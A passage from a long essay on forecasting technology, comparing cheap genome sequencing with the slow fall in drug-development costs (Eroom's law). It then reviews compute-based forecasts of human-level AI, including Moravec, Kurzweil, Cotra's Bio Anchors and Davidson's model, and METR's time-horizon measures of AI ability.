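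One reason for the delay is that reading a genome is much easier than understanding it. Common diseases mostly involve many genetic variants, each with a small effect. Researchers have found statistical links between more than 70,000 variants and human traits, but Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand note that most of these variants are still poorly understood. In 2006, NHGRI hoped that a $1,000 genome would let doctors sequence patients' genomes during routine care. The cost has been below $1,000 for years, yet most patients have never had their genome sequenced.

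### Eroom's law

Understanding a disease still leaves the work of finding a drug for it, and this has become far more expensive. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. The result had halved about every nine years since 1950:

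$$N(t) = N_{1950} \times 2^{-(t-1950)/9}$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of new drugs per billion dollars in year $t$. It halved 6.7 times in sixty years, so by 2010 a dollar of research produced about a hundredth as many new drugs as in 1950. This decline is called Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because it happened while the tools of drug research became orders of magnitude cheaper. Chemists could make and test many more molecules, and biologists could read far more DNA.

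Drug approvals stayed at roughly 20 to 30 a year, but to keep them there the industry had to increase its spending by about 8% a year after inflation. That could not continue indefinitely. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the industry's net income was about twice its research spending in the early 1960s, and that research spending now exceeds net income.

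Scannell considers competition from old drugs arguably the most important cause. When a drug's patent expires, copies called generics usually end up selling for around 10% of the original price, and the drug works as well as ever. Generics rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% today. A new blood pressure drug would have to beat several good, cheap ones, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has had less success.

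Regulation is another proposed cause. Each safety scandal led regulators to demand more evidence, and they rarely relaxed the rules afterwards. Scannell adds that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s experimented on patients in ways that may have been very productive but would be unacceptable now. A further cause proposed in the 2012 paper is that companies added staff and projects whenever they had money. This may have raised costs, but waste alone seems unlikely to explain a hundredfold change over 60 years.

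The remaining explanation concerns the laboratory models of disease, such as infected mice or cells in a dish, that companies use to choose which molecules to test in people. Scannell argues that a model's accuracy usually matters more than the number of molecules a company can test with it. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the true effects of the candidate drugs follow a bell curve, and the laboratory score has a correlation $\rho$ with the true effect. If a company picks the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates, its expected true effect is $\rho$ times the expected highest score, with both measured in standard deviations above the average candidate.

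| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 | 1.93 | 1.54 |

Testing 10,000 candidates using a model with a correlation of 0.4 yields a drug about as good as testing 100 using a model with a correlation of 0.6. Testing a hundred times faster therefore brings almost no benefit if the model's correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

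Scannell thinks this has happened across the industry. Good models, such as those for bacterial infections, led to good drugs, which became generics and left little reason to use the models again. The diseases that remain commercially attractive are the ones with poor models. Companies also have little incentive to build better models, because once a trial publicly shows that a new approach works, competitors can copy it.

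This account fits the long, gradual decline better than the others, but the data can't show how much each cause contributed because regulation, competition from generics and the choice of diseases all changed over the same decades.

### Has the decline stopped?

The decline continued at the old rate until around 2010. Approvals have since roughly doubled, and Scannell attributes much of the increase to genetics. When a rare disease has a simple genetic cause, researchers can identify the patients who share it and build an accurate model of the disease. Cheap sequencing therefore helped produce new drugs, but mainly for rare diseases. Counting approvals overstates the recovery because the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen.

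The consultancy Deloitte has tracked the largest drug companies since 2010. Its *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. US consumer prices rose by about 50% over that period, so the real cost rose by a factor of about 1.5. At the old rate, it would have risen by a factor of 3.2. These companies' research has kept getting less efficient, but more slowly than before.

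Financial returns look better, though they depend heavily on one group of drugs. Deloitte's estimate of the return on research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%.

*The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023, also found that efficiency had recently stabilised, but that too many drugs still failed in late trials for a sustained turnaround. The research firm IQVIA (2026) sees evidence that AI is raising success rates at small companies built around it, but not yet that it is making drug development faster or more efficient overall. IQVIA also reports that clinical development times have lengthened again. The evidence up to 2026 therefore supports a slower decline or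 a plateau, but not yet a lasting recovery.

### The slowest remaining step

When one step in a process becomes cheaper, the most it can save is its own share of the total. If a step accounts for a share $s$ of the cost and becomes $k$ times cheaper, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

$$1 - s + \frac{s}{k}$$

If sequencing is 10% of a project's cost, a fall in its price can reduce the total by at most 10%, however steep the fall. The same limit applies to time if the steps have to happen one after another.

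As with wind farms, a steady fall in the cost of one part has less and less effect on the total cost. Suppose, for illustration, that interpreting a patient's genome costs $5,000. With sequencing at its 2006 cost, the total is about $10.5 million, nearly all of it for sequencing. By October 2011 the total is $12,700, and by May 2022 it is $5,500. A ninefold fall in the price of sequencing, from $525 to $60, then reduces the total by only 8%.

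In drug development, clinical trials are usually the slow and expensive step. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) reports that the number of drugs in development worldwide rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, before dipping slightly in 2026. That is a fourfold increase, while US approvals only about doubled. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes approved drugs under study for new uses, but they suggest that companies have plenty of molecules to test and lack reliable ways to tell before a trial which ones will work.

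A forecaster can look for such a bottleneck in advance by listing the steps between the cheap input and the outcome, then estimating how long each takes and what it costs. For a gene-based drug, the steps are finding the gene, working out what it does, designing a molecule, testing it in the laboratory and running trials for years. Cheap sequencing makes finding the gene much faster but hardly shortens the trials. In 2000 a forecaster could have seen that a drug available by 2020 would have to start trials by about 2012, which left little time to work out the biology.

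### Consequences that did arrive

Benefits came sooner where sequencing had been the main obstacle, most clearly in research itself. Collins's laboratory and several others found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, after spending years and an estimated $50 million. By 2010, Collins wrote, a good graduate student could do the same work in a few days. In the early 2000s, researchers wanted to compare the genomes of more than 250 people, but sequencing them in full might have cost $2.5 billion, so they read selected portions instead. At NHGRI's 2022 cost per genome, sequencing 250 genomes would cost about $130,000.

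Prenatal tests also arrived quickly. Fragments of DNA from the placenta circulate in a pregnant woman's blood. If the fetus has a third copy of chromosome 21, which causes Down's syndrome, slightly more fragments come from that chromosome. When a tenth of the fragments come from the placenta, the excess is only 5%, so a laboratory has to count many thousands of fragments to detect it reliably. Second-generation machines made this affordable, and companies began selling the test in 2011, about three years after the break in costs. Little else had to change, because the test needs only a blood sample, and doctors already knew what an extra chromosome meant and could confirm the result with an established procedure.

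Public health laboratories now sequence bacteria to trace food poisoning outbreaks. If samples from patients in different cities have almost identical genomes, the patients probably caught the infection from the same source. A bacterial genome is several hundred times smaller than a human one, and investigators can use the match without knowing what any of the genes do.

The Covid-19 vaccines show that sequencing is fast but speeds up only part of vaccine development. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after about 11 months of testing and preparing for production.

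Even 11 months was very fast. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. So the slow steps can be shortened when enough people are willing to pay for it, but the drug industry did not keep that pace. Deloitte found that the urgency faded as the emergency passed, and that large final-stage trials took 12% longer in 2024.

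## Dating human-level AI from computing power

Cheap sequencing alone did not produce the drugs people expected, because a new drug also needed several other things. Many forecasts of human-level AI, by contrast, assume that once developers have enough computing power, the other requirements will soon be met. Forecasters have used the same method since the 1970s. They estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs, project how much developers will have each year, and find the first year in which developers will have enough.

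If developers have $C_0$ now, need $C^*$, and multiply what they have by $g$ every year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(C^*/C_0)}{\log_{10} g}$$

If an estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI is off by a factor of ten, the predicted date shifts by $1/\log_{10} g$ years, where $g$ is the factor by which computing power grows each year. The shift is two and a half years if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and one year if it grows tenfold. An error in $g$ scales the whole predicted wait.

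### Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because computer vision programs could already imitate what the retina does. He estimated that it detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second in all. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take $10^{14}$ instructions per second.

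His earlier estimates were lower. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls starting in 1974 with an estimate of $10^{12}$, which he thought a project on the scale of Apollo could reach in about ten years. He raised the figure to $10^{13}$ for his 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to Yudkowsky (2021) in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the book forecast that supercomputers would reach $10^{13}$ by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive at the same time.

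The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec had forecast. By his account, several supercomputers had passed $10^{13}$ operations per second by the early 2000s, though Yudkowsky dates this to 2008. Moravec's later forecast, that a $1,000 machine would reach $10^{14}$ in the 2020s, was about right. A $999 Nvidia graphics card launched in 2025 peaks at about $5.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second at ordinary precision, and passes $10^{14}$ at the lower precision that AI programs use.

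Human-level AI did not arrive in 2010. By then, Moravec had separated the date he expected it from the date he expected the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after the hardware became affordable.

Ray Kurzweil's hardware forecast did much worse. Yudkowsky reports that in 2001 Kurzweil put the brain at $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. A graphics card that cost about $1,200 in 2023 peaked at $5 \times 10^{13}$ at ordinary precision and $4 \times 10^{14}$ at 8-bit precision, so he was off by a factor of at least 50. He had assumed that progress would keep accelerating. His forecast for 2049 was ten billion times higher than for 2023, which implies a doubling about every nine months. In Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's data on graphics processors, a doubling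 took about two and a half years. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, is still three years away. If AI reaches that level by then, it will have done so without the cheap hardware he expected to come first.

Moravec's 2010 date left out the computing power needed to train an AI, which is far greater than the power needed to run it. Moravec saw part of this by 1998, when he wrote that factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power would do the learning and copy the results into each robot. Later estimates of this ratio were much higher.

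### What Ajeya Cotra thought AI would need

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, that tried to estimate the training requirement. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This defines the model by its effects, but Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) suggests that it would probably have to be about as smart as a person.

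Cotra started from an estimate by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that the brain does between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second. She took a middle value of $10^{15}$ and multiplied it by ten, because AI seemed less efficient than nature. She then used scaling laws, which relate the size of a neural network to the amount of training it needs, to estimate the operations required to train a network that runs at $10^{16}$ operations per second:

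$$C^* \approx H \times 10^{30}$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of seconds it takes to find out whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It might be one second for playing a slot machine and ten years for starting a company. Nobody knew which horizon human-level AI would need, so Cotra used three ranges. She also made three estimates that compare AI with a human childhood, the genome and the whole of evolution.

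| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Everything one brain computes while growing up | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, $H$ up to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15 or 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a long horizon | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, $H$ from 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
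| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, $H$ from 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20 or 15% |
| Evolution | Everything all animals' neurons have ever computed | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report. The guide gives the long horizon 20% and the short one 15%, whereas Alexander has them the other way round. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

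Some of these estimates are very rough. For evolution, Cotra multiplied $10^{16}$ seconds by $10^{20}$ animals and $10^5$ operations per second for each, as if every animal computed only as much as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, a brain doing $10^{15}$ operations per second for $10^9$ seconds gives only $10^{24}$ operations, hardly more than OpenAI used to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra raised this anchor's median to $10^{28}$, partly because models trained with nearly $10^{24}$ operations already existed and had not transformed anything.

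Her figures also show that Moravec's training ratio of 1,000 was far too low. On the medium-horizon anchor, training the model in a year would require a computer about 100 billion times as fast as one just fast enough to run it.

### What Cotra thought developers could afford

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. She expected the number of operations a dollar buys, about $10^{17}$ in 2020, to double every two and a half years. She also expected algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Multiplying training compute by the gains from better methods gives effective compute, which has to reach the anchor.

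The table shows a simplified version of the projection, in which algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years and the US economy grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Spending on largest run | Operations per dollar | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3 million | $10^{17}$ | 1 | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 2025 | $1 billion | $4 \times 10^{17}$ | 4 | $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ |
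| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 16 | $1.4 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 64 | $1.3 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 256 | $1.2 \times 10^{33}$ |
| 2045 | $440 billion (ceiling) | $1.0 \times 10^{20}$ | 1,024 | $4.6 \times 10^{34}$ |
| 2050 | $510 billion (ceiling) | $4.1 \times 10^{20}$ | 4,096 | $8.6 \times 10^{35}$ |

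Effective compute grows by a factor of 5.6 a year until 2025, 2.5 a year until spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s, and 1.8 a year after that. It passes the medium-horizon anchor in about 2044. Cotra's full calculation, which combined all the anchors with wide uncertainty around each, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

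### Tom Davidson's extension

Bio Anchors assumes AI has no effect on its own development until transformative AI arrives. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, published a model in which AI gradually takes over tasks, including those in AI research and chip design, so progress speeds up before AI can do everything.

Davidson measured AI by the share of tasks it could profitably do, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He estimated that AI would need about 100 times more effective compute to go from 1% of tasks to 20%, and then another 10,000 times more to reach 100%. He estimated that doing every task would require $10^{36}$ operations with 2022 algorithms. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), adding the feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The interactive version of the model gave about 2040.

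### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander's 2026 review compares Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with data from Epoch AI, using an update of Davidson's model that John Crox published in 2025. Both forecasters came close on the price of computing power and on spending, even though companies have since spent so much on data centres. Neither allowed for longer training runs, which added a little to the growth in computing power used for training.

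The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled. Physical compute also grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

Cotra had relied mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, an efficiency improvement of 72% a year. Cotra lowered this rate to 30%, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and a tripling. The rest of the gap arises because the paper's 72% was itself well below a tripling. Alexander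 explains that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. The blogger Nostalgebraist also pointed out how little evidence supported the estimate, though he thought the model depended mostly on Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had used single values for uncertain rates, which made the model overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026.

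Testing different inputs may not reveal such an error if the values aren't extreme enough. In 2022 Alexander changed several inputs at once. He cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of output, assumed a slower fall in hardware prices, and used Hernandez and Brown's rate of algorithmic progress without Cotra's adjustment. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But the faster algorithmic progress offset the lower spending and slower hardware progress, and he didn't try anything close to a tripling every year.

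### Twelve orders of magnitude at different speeds

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, from $10^{23}$ operations to roughly $10^{35}$. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the wait is

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years}$$

and at 10.7-fold growth it is about 12. Counting from 2020, the first rate gives 2042 and the second gives 2032.

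Crox's update uses different growth figures, 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model and about 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. The higher figures nearly agree, since Crox assumed that physical compute grows four- to fivefold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The lower ones are harder to reconcile. In the settings Crox lists for the original model, world output grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips by 19%, and the share of chips used for training by 55%. Together these multiply training compute by 1.9 each year. Better software multiplies that by about 1.2, and slow gains in hardware bring the total to roughly 2.5.

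Alexander's 3.6 implies faster growth in physical compute. It equals his figure for the actual growth of physical compute, so it may be a mistake. But both baselines fit some part of Cotra's forecast. In the simplified projection above, effective compute grows by an average of 3.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2030, and by 2.5-fold a year for most of the period after 2025. Constant growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach $10^{35}$ in 2042, while the simplified projection reaches it in about 2046 because spending growth slows.

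The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median at a constant rate, starting from GPT-3 in 2020.

| Anchor | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2031 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2041 | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2048 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2054 | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2064 | 2051 | 2037 |

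Faster growth makes the predicted dates earlier and closer together. The anchors' dates are 33 years apart at 2.5-fold growth, but only 13 years apart at 10.7-fold. If growth could stay at 10.7-fold, the choice of anchor would matter much less than Cotra's critics thought.

Alexander overstates how much the growth rates explain in writing that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives human-level AI in 2030. In Crox's calculation, the new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ operations, after estimating that AI in late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and Crox settled on about 2030 after allowing for other scenarios.

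The 2.5% is a judgement, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. In the most aggressive scenario, AI would be able to do every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

### Do the anchors tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, rejected this method in 2021. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can chart the first, but they know almost nothing about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the forecast.

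Yudkowsky compares the anchors to the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. Nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we don't know the details.

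He also thought Cotra's dates were too late. Researchers look for the most efficient way to reach a goal, so over 30 years they would probably find methods far better than the one whose computing needs she estimated.

Alexander replies that no such new method has appeared. Scaling laws have mostly held, and progress since 2020 has come mainly from larger training runs and steady gains in efficiency. He also defends the strange anchors, arguing that they hardly affect the result because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel and the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is near the average. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting shorter timelines, but thinks they shortened because existing methods worked sooner than expected.

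In a reply on the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that averaging helps only when each estimate comes from sound reasoning. If a forecaster gives 10% weight to a calculation about nematodes, the critic said, readers should doubt the middle estimates too. The critic also said that reasoning models, which use more computing power on each answer, were the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, because they improved abilities without a matching increase in training compute. Another commenter answered that extra computing per answer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

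Yudkowsky is right that the estimate of how much computing power human-level AI requires remains the weakest part of the method. Researchers can now check Cotra's figures for spending, prices and algorithms against data, but nobody will know the requirement until someone builds the AI. Alexander judges the anchors partly by his impression of how far AI has come and how far it has left to go. At the growth rates he reports, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor, the lowest one, in about 2024, but AI did not transform the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That is evidence against the lifetime anchor, but it doesn't show which of the others is right.

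Still, the 20-watt argument proves less than Yudkowsky claims. For years, more training has reliably made AI better, while more electricity does not by itself, so forecasters have a reason to extrapolate compute even if the brain is a poor guide to how much human-level AI needs. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the report more narrowly, as a way to set limits on the date. That justifies using anchors as extreme as evolution, but Cotra also published probabilities by year, which turned out to be too low for early dates.

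### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic efficiency may be growing even faster than threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put models on a common scale of ability and estimated that efficiency had grown about sixfold a year. Over ten years, efficiency multiplies by 14 if it improves 30% a year, by about 59,000 if it triples each year, and by about 60 million if it grows sixfold each year.

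It would be hard to find one correct rate, because the rate depends on the level of performance. Alexander quotes a chess example from Paul Christiano, who worked with Cotra on her report. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power. With modern hardware, it could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But no realistic amount of hardware would bring the old programs up to 2015 standards, and by that measure software mattered more.

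The same problem affects AI training, because some methods help mainly large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of $10^{20}$ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of $10^{25}$. A researcher who tested it only on small models would miss most of the gain. Some of the measured algorithmic progress would also disappear if training runs stopped growing, so the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and training compute are not independent.

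The measurement is harder still because laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent gains in ability.

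If training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ operations, at least 12 times as much as most of these Claude models used. However, the trend describes the industry's largest runs, while Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of one company's models. Commenters on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, pointed out that his figure includes training after the first stage and that Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded it.

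Effective compute may still have grown as fast as researchers thought, despite the disclosure. They infer algorithmic progress by comparing a model's ability with the compute used to train it. If a model used a quarter of the compute they thought, its algorithms must have been four times more efficient, so its effective compute, the product of the two, is unchanged. Multiplying the sixfold estimate by an older estimate of compute growth could give the wrong result, because the two may rely on different figures for the same models.

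Kaplan's figure changes which trend a forecaster should worry about. In the simplified version of Cotra's projection, the largest run of 2025 uses $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations before any gains from algorithms. Most Claude models of 2026 used less than a quarter of that. For these models, Cotra overestimated compute, and her error about algorithms was larger than the older estimates suggested.

### How long can spending and power keep growing?

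Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. US output is about $31 trillion a year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling annually, it would pass 1% of US output in early 2028 and all of it in 2031, so its growth has to slow well before then.

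Training runs could keep growing for longer than total spending, because that spending also covers experiments and serving customers. If a company's largest training run uses 5% of its computing power, for example, the run could grow twentyfold with no increase in the total. At fourfold growth a year, that would take just over two years and leave no computing power for experiments or customers.

Electricity is another limit. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in practice and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations lasting 100 days therefore needs about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts. A run of $10^{29}$ operations over the same period would need 40 gigawatts, or about 8% of average US electricity generation. Chips five times as efficient would reduce this to 8 gigawatts, the output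 of about eight large nuclear reactors.

Crox expected energy to become a serious constraint at about $10^{29}$ operations, the supply of chips and data at about $10^{30}$, and communication delays within data centres at about $10^{31}$. Growth of 3.6-fold a year from $10^{26}$ operations in late 2026 would reach the energy constraint in about 2032. It would arrive sooner if the older, higher estimates of training compute were right. But money is likely to slow growth before energy does, and before 2031, when steady growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

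What happens next depends on whether algorithmic progress can continue without more spending. If efficiency still tripled every year and a dollar bought 32% more computing each year, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year, or by an order of magnitude every 20 months.

Davidson's model suggests that algorithms would slow down too. In Crox's version, the people and computing power devoted to software research grow 2.4-fold a year, and each doubling of these inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency:

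$$2.4^{1.25} \approx 3$$

If these inputs grew by only 30% a year, algorithms would improve by about 39% a year. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, and gaining an order of magnitude would take nearly four years. A forecast that was two orders of magnitude short when spending stalled would be about seven and a half years late.

AI could make up for some of the missing inputs by doing research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that this might speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Davidson's model includes this effect, but how soon it becomes large depends on the share of AI research that AI can already do, which Crox could only place between 1% and 10% for 2024.

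## Extrapolating measures of AI ability

Forecasters who base their predictions on computing power have to guess how much of it human-level AI needs. They can avoid that guess by extrapolating a measure of AI ability, such as the score on a set of test problems, to the level that interests them. But the forecast then depends on the scale used to measure ability. Compute has a natural unit, the operation, whereas somebody has to invent a scale for ability.

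### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known scale is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

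Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR paid experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, $t$. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its results:

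$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Setting $p$ to 0.8 shows that the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $4^{1/\beta}$.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which means $\beta$ is about 0.86. If the curve kept that shape, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of eight hours and a 99% horizon of 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because a few faulty tasks could distort them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) expresses the gap between 50% and 80% horizons as a delay. If horizons double every seven months, models need about 14 months to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length.

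The researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and fitted a line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. If the trend were to continue, the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If all the measured horizons were ten times too long, that date would be only 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years.

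The horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project. When METR timed fixes to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task for a contractor might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. A model with a two-hour horizon can also have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

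### The latest figures

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. It also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%.

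METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a month of work by mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in the original extrapolation.

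The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

But the same proportional increase in task length may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so their measured growth in those years probably overstates how much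 they improved.

### Why percentage scores are not linear

Most measures of AI ability are percentages of test questions answered correctly. If models improve steadily, these scores usually follow an S-curve with a ceiling near 100%. After a rise from 2% to 4% in one year, a forecast of 6% for the next year would therefore tend to be too low. Forecasters usually correct for this by extrapolating the log-odds of the score $s$, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, as Marchetti did with market shares. On this scale, the step from 2% to 4% is 0.71, which is close to the step from 10% to 20% (0.81) and much larger than the step from 10% to 12% (0.20).

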